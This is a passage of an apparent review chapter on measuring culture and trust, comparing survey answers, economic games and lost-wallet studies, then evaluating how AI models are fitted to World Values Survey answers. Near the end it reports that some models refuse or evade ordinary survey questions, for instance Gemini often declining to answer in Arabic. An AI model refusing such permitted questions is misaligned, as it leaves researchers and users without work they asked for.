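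Survey answers match behaviour much more closely when the question specifies the partner. In one wave of the Spanish survey, the question named a group, such as people from Madrid or supporters of a particular party, and participants then played with a member of that group. The correlation between answer and choice rose from 0.05 to 0.40 on average. Part of the increase may come from strong feelings about rival parties and regions, which would affect both the answer and the choice. Still, the result fits the Harvard finding about strangers and suggests that the phrase "most people" accounts for much of the weak correlation between answers and choices.

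### Who the games leave out

Most trust games, like most ultimatum games, have students as players, and students seem to represent their countries poorly. Carlin and colleagues compared survey and game measures of trust with national income. Across all their studies, survey answers explained 18 per cent of the variation in income and game choices explained 8 per cent. When they dropped the student samples, survey answers explained 20 per cent and game choices 26 per cent. Only 40 studies remained, so the exact figures are uncertain.

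There is no simple way to correct for the use of student samples. In German data that Naef and Schupp analysed, students sent 61 per cent of their money and other people 50 per cent, though the sample included only 47 students. An earlier Dutch study had found students to be much less trusting than the general population. Representative samples can also be biased, because people must trust the interviewer enough to take part. In German surveys of people new to the survey organisation, those who refused to play reported less trusting behaviour in the past than those who agreed. In a long-running panel, where participants already knew the organisation, refusal was unrelated to trust.

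Lin and Gelfand raise a more basic objection in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?* ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They argue that the survey question and the game both measure trust in strangers when there are no safeguards, a form of trust typical of Western societies. Elsewhere, people may rely on one another just as much, but through family, long acquaintance or mutual obligations. A game with an anonymous stranger removes these ties, so a society could look distrustful only because the researchers excluded the people its members trust.

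Lin and Gelfand combined five international datasets, three from surveys and two from games. Trust tended to be higher in countries culturally closer to the United States, but the average correlation was only 0.16. Trust correlated more strongly with individualism and with the quality of institutions such as courts (0.37 for each).

These correlations do not show that the measures are biased. If good courts make it safer to deal with strangers, people in countries with good courts will trust strangers more, and an accurate measure should reflect that. Lin and Gelfand themselves cite an experiment in which institutions that deterred corruption made participants more trusting. A low score is evidence that people are wary of strangers, but Lin and Gelfand's argument does show that it doesn't mean they place little trust in anyone. An agent that arranges purchases from unknown sellers could use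 the score, but an agent that helps a family business deal with relatives should not.

### Lost envelopes and lost wallets

Trust in strangers is partly a prediction about their honesty, and researchers can test both by deliberately losing something valuable. Glaeser and colleagues offered each of their students a chance at $10. An assistant would drop the money in a public place, in an envelope addressed to the student. Each student named the sum she would value as much as this chance, and the experimenters then drew a sum at random. If it was higher than hers, she received it, and if it was lower, they dropped the envelope. Under these rules she does best by naming her true value, which depends on how likely she thinks a passer-by is to post the envelope.

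Students who gave the trusting survey answer valued the drop only 20 cents more than the others did, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who said that strangers can be trusted valued it 68 cents more. The business students in Chicago were asked to imagine losing a wallet with $1,000 on a busy street, where the finder knew their name and address. On average, they put the chance of getting it back at 35 per cent. Students who expected to get the wallet back were more likely to say that most people can be trusted.

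Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, measured how people behave when they are handed a lost wallet. In 40 countries, research assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, museums, post offices and other public places. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street and to be in a hurry, and asked the employee to deal with it. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also contained the equivalent of about $13. The team recorded whether the employee emailed the owner.

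Employees reported 51 per cent of the wallets with money and 40 per cent of those without, and they reported wallets with money more often in nearly every country. A selfish employee would do the opposite, since an empty wallet offers nothing to steal. Reporting rates ranged from well under a quarter in China to about three quarters in Switzerland.

Members of the same team (Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues) then compared these rates with survey measures in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?* Reporting rates were clearly higher in countries where more people said that most people can be trusted, and in countries where more people endorsed moral obligations towards people outside their own circle. This supports a suggestion by Glaeser and colleagues that the trust question might be a poor guide to any one person's trust but still a good guide to how trustworthy a society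 is.

It is harder to reconcile with Johnson and Mislin's analysis, in which the same survey answers were unrelated to how much money trustees returned. The difference may come from the situations. A trustee, usually a student, decides how to share a windfall and breaks no rule by keeping it, whereas an employee who ignores a lost wallet neglects a duty to its owner and may also be following the habits of her workplace. People answering the survey question probably think of everyday encounters like the lost wallet more often than of anything like a trust game.

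The low rate in China provoked a dispute about whether emailing the owner is a fair test of honesty. An employee could also keep a lost wallet safe until the owner comes back, which may seem more natural where people seldom use email for such things. *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* (Yang et al., 2023) repeated the experiment in China and checked for both responses. As in the original study, few employees emailed the owner, but a much larger share kept the wallet safe for the owner.

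The original data also showed lower email rates in more collectivist countries, while within China wallets were more likely to be recovered in more collectivist provinces. Yang and colleagues argue that collectivism affects what people first do with a lost wallet, not only whether they are honest. They studied only one country, so their results cannot be used to correct the ranking of countries. Other countries might also have higher recovery rates if somebody went back for the wallets.

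The dispute shows that behaviour can be misread as easily as a survey answer. The researchers observed a real choice in a natural setting and had no questionnaire to translate, but they still had to decide which action counted as honest. An AI system trained to copy the email rate would learn that Chinese employees neglect lost property, when many were looking after it.

### Survey questions chosen to predict paid choices

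Paid games are expensive to run in dozens of countries, and general survey questions predict behaviour poorly. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid both problems with the Global Preferences Survey, which they describe in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. The survey covers about 80,000 people in 76 countries and measures patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and the tendency to return favours and punish unfairness.

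Survey designers usually write a question because it seems to describe the value they have in mind. Falk and colleagues let behaviour decide. They first had about 400 students in Bonn make choices for real money and answer a long list of candidate questions on the same topics. For each preference, they looked for the small set of questions whose answers together best predicted the paid choices. With two questions, the prediction has the form

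predicted choice = *a* + *b*₁*q*₁ + *b*₂*q*₂

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the answers and the weights *b*₁ and *b*₂ come from the students' data. The survey then used these weights to turn answers from around the world into scores.

Some of the selected questions pose a hypothetical choice with specific amounts. For altruism, respondents imagine unexpectedly receiving a sum of money and say how much they would give to a good cause. The others ask respondents to rate themselves, for instance on how willing they are to give to good causes without expecting anything in return.

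Questions that predict the choices of students in Bonn need not work elsewhere, and even if they do, their weights might not carry over. Bauer, Chytilová and Miguel (2020), in *Using survey questions to measure preferences*, tested this with people on low incomes in Nairobi. Hypothetical choices predicted paid choices about patience, risk and altruism well, but self-ratings were unrelated to the paid choices. We would expect this from the reference-group effect, since people need a standard of comparison to rate their own generosity but not to divide an imaginary sum.

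One validation study in one city does not show how the survey performs in the other countries, but it is a practical reason to prefer the questions about definite amounts. There is no such choice for trust, which the survey measures with a single self-description: respondents say how far they assume that people have only the best intentions. In Lin and Gelfand's data, national averages on this item correlate with the quality of institutions at 0.25, compared with 0.70 for the WVS question. The two sets of countries are not identical, but a gap this large suggests that the questions measure different things, and that an engineer who switched from one to the other would change the target.

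## What a choice in a game reveals

Falk and colleagues selected their survey questions by how well the answers predicted paid choices, which treats the choices as better evidence than the answers. A paid choice shows what someone will give up money for, but not which norm they were following, or whether they were following one at all, because people can share a norm and choose differently, or make the same choice under different norms.

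### One norm, two choices

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, separate a norm from people's willingness to follow it. In their model, the attractiveness of an action *a* is

*u*(*a*) = *V*(money kept) + *γN*(*a*)

Here *V* is the value a person places on the money she keeps. *N*(*a*) is how appropriate people collectively judge the action to be, from −1 for very inappropriate to +1 for very appropriate. The weight *γ* (gamma) is how much she cares about doing what others consider appropriate, and someone with a *γ* of 0 takes as much money as she can. A norm in this model is the whole set of ratings, one for each possible action, so it includes how bad the alternatives to the best action are.

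Suppose a dictator has 10 dollars and can give either 0 or 5, and *V* is the number of dollars she keeps. The table shows her choice in three invented countries, each with its own ratings and typical *γ*.

| Country | *N* of giving 0 | *N* of giving 5 | *γ* | Value of giving 0 | Value of giving 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | −1 | +1 | 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 + 3 = 8 | gives 5 |
| M | −1 | +1 | 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5 + 2 = 7 | gives 0 |
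| P | 0 | +0.8 | 7 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 5 + 5.6 = 10.6 | gives 5 |

People in L and M have the same norm but behave differently. An engineer who compared only the gifts would group L with P because people in both behave identically, even though keeping everything is as bad as an action can be in L and neutral in P.

More data of the same kind would not help. The dictator gives 5 whenever

*γ* × (*N*(5) − *N*(0)) > 5

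so her choice reveals only whether this product exceeds 5. A strict norm that she cares about a little and a mild norm that she cares about a lot can produce the same number. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure *N* separately.

### Paying people to report the norm

Krupka and Weber described a dictator game to 199 people recruited at universities in Pittsburgh and Michigan. Without ever playing the game, these participants rated each of the eleven possible gifts, from $0 to $10, on the four-point scale of appropriateness described in the first section. The experimenters then drew one action at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one.

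The participants could all have earned the money by giving every action the same rating, but they had no way to agree on this. They needed an answer that others would also find obvious, and a shared norm supplies one. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral middle category because it would have been an obvious answer for people who had no norm in mind.

On a scale from −1 to +1, participants rated the appropriateness of giving nothing at −0.80 on average and of giving half at +0.87. They disagreed sharply about giving away all $10, which averaged only +0.18, with 43 per cent rating it very appropriate and 26 per cent very inappropriate.

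Other participants rated a "bully" version, in which both people start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The eleven possible final divisions are the same as before, but the actions are different. To end with $8, a dictator in the standard game gives $2, which the first group rated at −0.44. In the bully game he takes $3, which the second group rated at −0.67.

Krupka and Weber derived two predictions from these ratings. Because taking even a little is rated quite inappropriate, more dictators in the bully game should settle for an equal split. But those who do take something should more often take everything, since taking less improves the rating only slightly. A separate group of 106 dictators then played one of the two versions for real money. Excluding the few who left the other person with more than half, 17 per cent split the money equally in the standard game and 37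 per cent in the bully game. Among those who left the other person with less than half, 40 per cent left nothing in the standard game and 52 per cent in the bully game.

From these choices, Krupka and Weber estimated that students would give up about $5.66 to take an action rated +1 instead of one rated −1. With *V* in dollars, *γ* is therefore about 2.83, and the model gives the following values.

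| Game | Keeping or taking everything | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 − 2.83 × 0.80 = 7.74 | 5 + 2.83 × 0.87 = 7.46 |
| Bully | 10 − 2.83 × 0.90 = 7.45 | 5 + 2.83 × 0.93 = 7.63 |

For a student with this *γ*, the small difference in ratings is enough to change which choice is better. The two values are close in both games, which is consistent with many students choosing each option.

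The ratings also explain why dictators share less when they can decline to play. In an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, average sharing fell by about half when dictators could instead take $10 without the other person ever learning of the game. Krupka and Weber's participants rated this option at −0.07, far better than the −0.80 for playing and keeping the $10. Both leave the dictator with $10 and the other person with nothing, so the two actions cannot be told apart from the final payments alone.

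Krupka and Weber describe the willingness to pay for appropriate behaviour as fairly constant across experiments. It was $5.68 in the data from Lazear and colleagues, but only $2.67 in a third experiment, by John List, in which dictators could also take a dollar. The last estimate is imprecise, but it gives some reason to doubt that one *γ* fits every situation, even among American students.

The method has held up reasonably well. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties gave similar ratings. The method also requires researchers to specify whose norm they mean, because participants must know whose answers to match. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, asked people born inside and outside the United States about tipping and punctuality, and had them try to match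 the answers of either someone from the same university or someone selected by place of birth. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, have since used the method to study norms about AI systems that divide money on a person's behalf.

Participants earn the payment by correctly guessing other people's ratings, so if they all misjudge one another in the same way, the ratings will reproduce the mistake.

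### Norms that people misjudge

Beliefs about others affect behaviour even in the dictator game, where nobody can send money back. Suppose a dictator follows norms conditionally, as in Bicchieri's definition, and will give half if she believes that at least 60 per cent of people do so and at least 60 per cent think one should. She believes that 70 per cent give half but only 50 per cent think one should, so she keeps the money. If she learns that the second figure is 80 per cent, she gives half. She would seem to an observer to have become less selfish, although neither her own opinion nor her willingness to follow norms has changed.

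*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that young married men in Riyadh tended to underestimate other men's support for women working outside the home. Few wives in Saudi Arabia do so, and husbands commonly have the final word on whether they can. In October 2017 the team brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in their session had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63 per cent, and nearly three quarters of the men guessed too low.

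The researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Each man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, the team phoned the men and asked about their wives' search for work. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Outcome | Men not shown the figure | Men shown the figure |
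|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the service | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8 | 16.2 |
| Wife had an interview for such a job | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4 | 9.4 |

All the differences except the one in employment are statistically significant. The information raised sign-ups from 21 to 34 per cent among men who had guessed correctly or too low, and had no clear effect on those who had guessed too high. The overall effect was about the same among men who had supported women working from the start, so it probably came from a change in what they believed about their neighbours.

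Men who privately said they supported women's work might only have been trying to sound modern. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran an online survey of about 1,500 married men across the country and used a *list experiment* for half of them. Respondents see a list of statements and report only how many they agree with, and only some lists include the sensitive statement. If the average count is 2.0 without it and 2.8 with it, about 80 per cent of people must agree with it, but nobody can tell which ones. The survey's estimate was 80 per cent, almost the same as the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

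In that national survey, only 4 per cent of the men had a wife working outside the home. A researcher who inferred values from behaviour would have concluded that Saudi men overwhelmingly objected to women doing so, but a survey question came much closer to their private opinions. The mistaken belief that men objected also affected women's decisions. A survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and doing so in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Eighteen per cent chose the malls, and the share was 15 points higher among women who first learned of the 82 per cent figure.

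Misjudging their neighbours can explain only part of the men's choices. Even after being told the correct figure, two thirds of them chose $5 over the job service. Some of their wives may not have wanted a job, and a man can think that women should be *allowed* to work without wanting his own wife to do so. A later survey of students at King Saud University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, found largely the same underestimation on questions about women's right to work, but markedly different patterns on questions about the effects on the family. People can evidently misjudge their society's opinion on one question and not on a closely related one.

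### From the laboratory to the street

The couriers' agent in the opening example would never play a dictator game, so a researcher who knew the norm, the weight and the beliefs behind a choice in a game would still have to show that the choice predicts what people do elsewhere. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) summarises six reasons for doubt, which the economists Steven Levitt and John List gave in 2007. Players know that experimenters are studying them, and their decisions are unlikely to stay anonymous. They bring an everyday context to the game that the experimenter cannot fully control. The stakes differ from those in ordinary life, and so do the people who take part. The rules also restrict what players can do and how long they have to do it.

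Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested the connection with 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, who came to a laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second day, they played seven games, including dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On the third day, they did a decoy task about consumer products. The experimenters paid each participant £30, partly in coins so that everyone had change, and let them leave one at a time.

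Outside the laboratory, each participant met a research assistant who asked for one of five things: help carrying two boxes, the loan of their phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself. Of those asked, 88 per cent helped with the boxes and 70 per cent lent their phone. Between 42 and 67 per cent of those asked to donate gave nothing, depending on the recipient.

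People behaved fairly consistently from one game to another, but their choices predicted almost nothing about their behaviour outside the games. Of 48 correlations between games and field behaviour, one was statistically significant, and chance would produce two or three. The games were hardly better at predicting the self-reports from the first day, with no correlation above 0.2. The published version reports a slightly different count. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, one of 40 correlations was significant, and none were after correcting for the number of tests.

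But each participant met only one of the assistants, so every comparison rests on between 44 and 73 people at most. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study would usually miss a weak relationship. The published article, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), adds a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which suggests that a weak relationship exists. About 40 per cent of the correlations in those studies were significant, and the average correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences between people.

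### Wells, beer and shared meat

Whether students will do a stranger a favour is a narrow test. Anthropologists can compare people's choices in games with months of observations of their daily lives. Gurven and Winking's *Collective Action in Action* did this among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who made fairly low ultimatum offers and never refused one in the earlier cross-cultural project. In the village of Cosincho, people played the dictator and ultimatum games for about a day's wage. The researchers also recorded who ate whose food, who visited whom and who served or drank home-brewed beer.

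While the researchers were there, the village finished digging a well, a real public good that anyone could use. The chief went from house to house asking every man to help, and 19 of 41 did so at least once. The number of days a man worked was not reliably correlated with how generous he had been in the games (−0.21 for dictator gifts and 0.14 for ultimatum offers). In a second village, a priest asked everyone to bring food to a feast. Members of 10 of the 85 households contributed food or work, and adults from 34 households came to eat. Contributing to the feast was unrelated to play in a game where a third person could pay to punish the dictator.

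Two of the 20 comparisons passed a lenient test of significance, and neither passed a stricter one. In those two, people who shared more of their food made higher ultimatum offers, and people who drank more of other households' beer gave less in the dictator game. The samples were small, with 18 men in the comparisons for the well and 14 people in those for food. Gurven and Winking calculated that they should still have seen about five significant results if every true correlation were 0.2, and 13 if every one were 0.4. Their data are therefore consistent with weak correlations, but not with moderate ones in every comparison.

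The different kinds of everyday generosity were hardly related to one another either. Men who worked more on the well came from households that served more beer, but none of the other 14 correlations was significant. There may therefore be no general generosity for a game to detect. Gurven and Winking conclude that costs, benefits and circumstances matter more than stable character. For example, none of those who lived far from the well helped dig it, as they had little reason to.

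The Hadza of Tanzania show the same mismatch across a whole society, since they share food widely but make low offers in the ultimatum game. Fear of gossip helps keep Hadza hunters sharing, and an anonymous game removes that fear. Both observations are accurate, but an engineer who had only the game results would design an agent that shares much less than the Hadza do in daily life.

Gurven and Winking add that money in a game is a windfall, whereas people usually have to work for what they share. In an earlier experiment they cite, dictators who had earned the money gave very little of it. The norm for sharing a gift from a foreign researcher may differ from the norm for sharing a day's catch.

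### What defenders of games reply

Krupka and Weber answer Levitt and List on whether experimental results generalise. Critics doubt that they do, because small changes in a game produce large changes in behaviour. Krupka and Weber reply that behaviour outside the laboratory is just as sensitive, because norms differ between situations there too. For example, people tip in a coffee shop but not in a fast-food restaurant, and they tip more readily in the United States than in Europe. On this view, researchers can apply an experiment's result to another situation if they measure the norms in both. This explanation fits the dictator games they analysed well, but they did not test it on behaviour outside experiments.

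Other defenders argue that game results can reflect a society's values even when they fail to predict what individuals do. Gurven and Winking themselves accept this, citing the Orma harambee and the gift customs of the Au and Gnau, but they acknowledge that these interpretations were made after the fact. Rustagi and colleagues provide firmer evidence from Ethiopia, where groups of herders with more conditional cooperators planted more trees in the forests they managed.

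A game may also predict individuals' behaviour better when it closely resembles that behaviour. Fehr and Leibbrandt studied shrimp fishers in Brazil who can cut holes in their buckets to let young shrimp escape, which protects the shared stock. Fishers who contributed more in a public goods game cut larger holes. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez count this study and the Ethiopian one among the positive results, but warn that researchers are more likely to publish a correlation than the absence of one. Researchers who find no link can also always say that the game was meant to measure something else.

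Another reply is that a single choice is a noisy measure, both in a game and in daily life. Whether someone donates on a particular afternoon depends on their mood, whether they are in a hurry and whether they are carrying coins. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, had people play three games on seven occasions and tracked their helpful acts for 14 days. Games correlated only weakly with single acts, but the correlation rose substantially as the researchers combined more observations of behaviour.

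An invented case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that generosity in games and in daily life have a true correlation of 0.5, but that one game or one day has a reliability of only 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the variation in it reflects lasting differences between people. The observed correlation between one game and one day is then

0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.10

Averaging *k* measurements with reliability *r* raises the reliability to *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For seven games this is 0.64, and for 14 days it is 0.78, so the correlation between the two averages is

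0.5 × √(0.64 × 0.78) ≈ 0.35

The people are the same in both calculations. Averaging cannot create a relationship where none exists, but Wang and Navarro-Martinez relied on participants' own accounts of their days, so some of the shared variation could come from people who like to appear generous in both settings.

In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, the same researchers also added contextual details of real donations to a dictator game, which made it much more predictive of behaviour in the field. But adding context makes it harder to compare cultures. Researchers stripped the games of context partly so that people in Boston and Muscat would face the same decision, and a game modelled on giving to a charity in one country may not resemble anything people do in another.

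## Fitting AI models to survey answers

Surveys supply most of the targets for cultural adaptation, partly because engineers can download the answers instead of running experiments. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues combined questions from the WVS and from Pew, an American polling organisation, into GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in each country answered. In 2024, Li and colleagues introduced CultureLLM, training models on WVS answers and, as Yao and colleagues describe, varying the wording to expand the data. In most current work, the engineer chooses questions, gets a model to answer them for a particular country, and measures how far its answers are from those of the people there.

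### From a survey question to a score

Some survey questions don't make sense when the respondent is a machine. For *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University left out WVS questions about the respondent's own health or happiness, the local neighbourhood, and the political parties of one country.

The engineer then prompts or trains the model to answer for a country. A prompt only has to name the country. In training, the engineer shows the model many questions with the country's answers and adjusts its internal weights until it gives those answers more often. The country's answer is usually the most common one. Yao and colleagues trained some of their comparison models in this way, on about 220 to 260 WVS examples per country. A drawback of using the most common answer is that a country where 51 per cent say yes produces the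 same training example as one where 95 per cent do.

To score the result, the Carnegie Mellon team used the normalised Wasserstein distance for questions whose options have an order. It measures how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with *K* options, the distance is

(|*F*₁ − *G*₁| + |*F*₂ − *G*₂| + … + |*F*ₖ₋₁ − *G*ₖ₋₁|) / (*K* − 1)

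where the sum runs over every option but the last. Each *F* is the share of people who chose that option or an earlier one, and each *G* is the same share for the model. A distance of 0 means that the two distributions are identical. The maximum, 1, means that all the people are at one end of the scale and the model is at the other.

The table shows an invented question about the importance of religion, with answers in per cent.

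| Answer | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Rather important | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Not very important | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Not at all important | 10 | 15 | 0 |

Adding up from the top gives 40, 70 and 90 per cent for the people and 30, 60 and 85 per cent for model A. The distance is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 3 ≈ 0.08. For model B, which always gives the same answer, it is (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10) / 3 ≈ 0.27. (For options without an order, the team used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares.)

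Model B is the more realistic of the two, because the team recorded only one answer for each combination of model, prompt, country and question. A single answer cannot match a divided population. Model B gives the single answer with the smallest distance. If it always gave people's most common answer, "very important", its distance would rise to 0.33. Scores of around 0.3 in such a study are therefore less bad than they look.

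### Prediction works better than role play

The researchers put each question to the models in four ways. In the first, they only translated it into a language of the country. In the second, the user mentioned being from the country. In the third, they told the model to answer as if it were from there, and in the fourth, they asked it how someone from there would answer.

The table shows how much closer each version brought the models to the human answers, compared with asking the same question in English without mentioning a country. Negative numbers mean the model moved further away.

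| Model | Language only | User's country | Role play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and Claude did equally well with role play. With GPT-5.4, prediction beat role play in all thirteen countries. The difference might have been larger with cleaner prompts, because every version, including the prediction one, ended with an instruction to pick the option closest to "your view" if unsure.

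Even the best gains are modest. GPT-5.4's distance from the human answers fell from 0.343 to 0.270 when it made predictions, although its answers moved by 0.261 on average. Newer models have replaced all four, so the numbers may be out of date, but the effect of the framing is a reason to check how any such score was produced. It is also unclear whether a model should change its answer when a user mentions being from Egypt, since an Egyptian who asks for advice has not asked for the average Egyptian's opinion.

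Gemini's top score is based on fewer questions than GPT-5.4's. The researchers could extract answers from Gemini for 79 per cent of the prediction questions, compared with 97 per cent for GPT-5.4, mainly because Gemini often refused to answer in Arabic.

The models improved most for countries whose values differ sharply from those of the English-speaking West, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained between 0.010 and 0.025, and Qwen got worse. Religion was the easiest subject to predict, and trust in institutions was much harder. GPT-5.4 predicted far too much trust for India and failed to predict the high level in China. The models seem to capture a country's broad reputation better than its less familiar attitudes.

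Jais, a model built for Arabic, moved further from the human answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco when it was asked to predict them, while all four general models moved closer.

### Groups within a country

A country's most common answer may suit few of its minorities. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to match the answers of groups within Singapore. They used 2,012 people's answers to 214 WVS questions and defined 98 groups by sex, age, ethnicity or religion, or by a pair of these. The target for each group was its most common answer to each question. The groups disagreed most about religion and least about trust and social ties. When asked to rate from 1 to 10 how essential it is to democracy that governments tax the rich and subsidise the poor, people aged 25 to 34 most often chose 5, while those aged 65 and over most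 often chose 10.

GPT-4.1, now several generations old, gave a group's most common answer 57.4 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to answer as a typical member. They then trained seven smaller models on 50 of the groups and tested them on the other 48, which combined characteristics in new ways, such as ethnicity with religion. Average accuracy rose from 45 to 62 per cent, and the best model improved from 36 to 72 per cent.

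The models may have improved without learning how the groups differ. All 214 questions appeared in both the training and the test, and on 49 of them every group had the same most common answer. A model could improve a great deal just by learning how Singaporeans in general answer each question.

The training had little effect on free-form answers. When an AI judge compared the models' written replies with GPT-4.1's, their win rate on values rose by 2.2 percentage points. Before training, the models were best at imitating young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Training narrowed the gap between groups in the number of correct answers but widened the gap in the size of the errors.

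Training on survey answers may even make a model match a population less well. *PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) scored models from 0 to 1 on how well they matched a population's personality, cultural norms, values and moral views. CultureLLM, which is trained on survey answers, scored 0.48 for the United States, 0.45 for India and 0.42 for Brazil. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model without this training, scored 0.52, 0.49 and 0.47. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the survey data. But like the weak carry-over in Singapore, the result fits a pattern in which training helps most when the test resembles the survey.

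Dey and colleagues trained models on people's choices between two AI responses and on generated explanations of each choice in terms of personality, values and moral intuitions. These models scored 8.59 per cent higher on average than the best alternative.

Yao and colleagues compared simulated respondents with real people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and found that simulated people with different backgrounds answered more alike than real ones did. In nearly every culture, the simulated answers were also closer to what participants believed their community valued than to participants' own values. In a place like Riyadh, where young men underestimated their neighbours' support for women working, such a model might also underestimate that support.

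### When the answers depend on the wording

The distance between a model's answers and human answers is of little use to an engineer if an irrelevant change to the question alters that distance. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that evaluations of cultural alignment are unreliable. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) cite that paper as evidence that models become highly sensitive to framing when they have to choose between two options.

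Rewording the instructions seems to change AI models' answers to questionnaires more than their answers about concrete cases. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had five AI models reword the instructions for a values questionnaire and for a set of everyday dilemmas. Between versions, a model's scores typically varied by 9.3 per cent of their average on the questionnaire and by 2.5 per cent on the dilemmas.

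Some models avoid value questions. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, put WVS questions directly to three small open models. Llama refused 10 per cent of the time when told only which country it was from, and 30 per cent of the time when given a detailed profile of a typical citizen. Qwen answered 5 or 6 out of 10 in 40 per cent of its responses. A position on the cultural map calculated from such answers partly reflects evasion.

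The profiles may also have contained errors. Dang and colleagues wrote them from average WVS answers and described a Dane as "not very happy" and a Mexican as "not at all happy". Large majorities in both countries normally report being happy, so the researchers may have read the scale backwards.

### From a questionnaire to a concrete case

People are more likely to ask an AI model how to decline a blind date their parents have arranged than how important tradition is. Survey answers are a good target for requests for practical advice only if they predict people's *situated judgements*, their views on what to do in a specific case described to them.

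Yao and colleagues tested this with Re³Culture, a dataset they collected in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. (The abstract mentions more than 700 participants, and the tables list 924.) Each participant filled in a 21-item questionnaire that measures Schwartz's ten basic values. They then chose questions from a large pool, keeping only those they rated as realistic, important in their culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere. For each question, they picked the values that mattered from a list of about a dozen, ranked them and wrote an answer.

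Participants did this once for what their community expects and once for their own view. For example, one Singaporean considered whether a person should stay in the background. This participant ranked modesty in public first for the community but personally ranked rewarding competence first, adding that nobody should have to avoid the spotlight.

The test checks whether the questionnaire puts a person's values in the same order as a concrete case does. Suppose a woman in Seoul scores highest on benevolence in the questionnaire, lower on security and lowest of the three on self-direction. When she then considers whether a daughter should take a job abroad, she ranks "making your own major life choices" first, followed by long-term financial security and caring for dependants. GPT-5.4 assigns each of these labels to one of Schwartz's ten values, in this case self-direction, security and benevolence.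 The value she ranked first gets two points and the others get one each. Since security and benevolence tie, the test compares only self-direction with security and self-direction with benevolence. Her questionnaire puts self-direction below both, so it scores 0 out of 2.

Across all participants, predictions from the questionnaire were right in about 53 per cent of such comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The answers contained some information, since predictions from the questionnaires of people with very different values were less accurate. But the order of values changed with the subject. Conformity received more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), while self-direction received about three times as much weight as conformity in questions about personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115).

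Several features of the test make a low score likely, and the use of an AI model to sort the values is one of them. GPT-5.4 had to assign every label to a single Schwartz value, although respecting someone's privacy, for instance, could belong under self-direction or security. Random sorting errors pull the result towards 50 per cent. If the true figure were 56 per cent and the errors turned half of the comparisons into coin tosses, the observed figure would be

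0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.53

The test also covers only the hardest part of the prediction. A questionnaire might be fairly good at showing which values a person will consider relevant, but the test compares only the values that a participant selected, and checks whether the one ranked first also scored higher than the others. That order was often unclear in the participants' own answers. An AI judge found that 95 per cent of the answers were consistent with the selected values, but that only about 35 per cent showed a strict order of priority.

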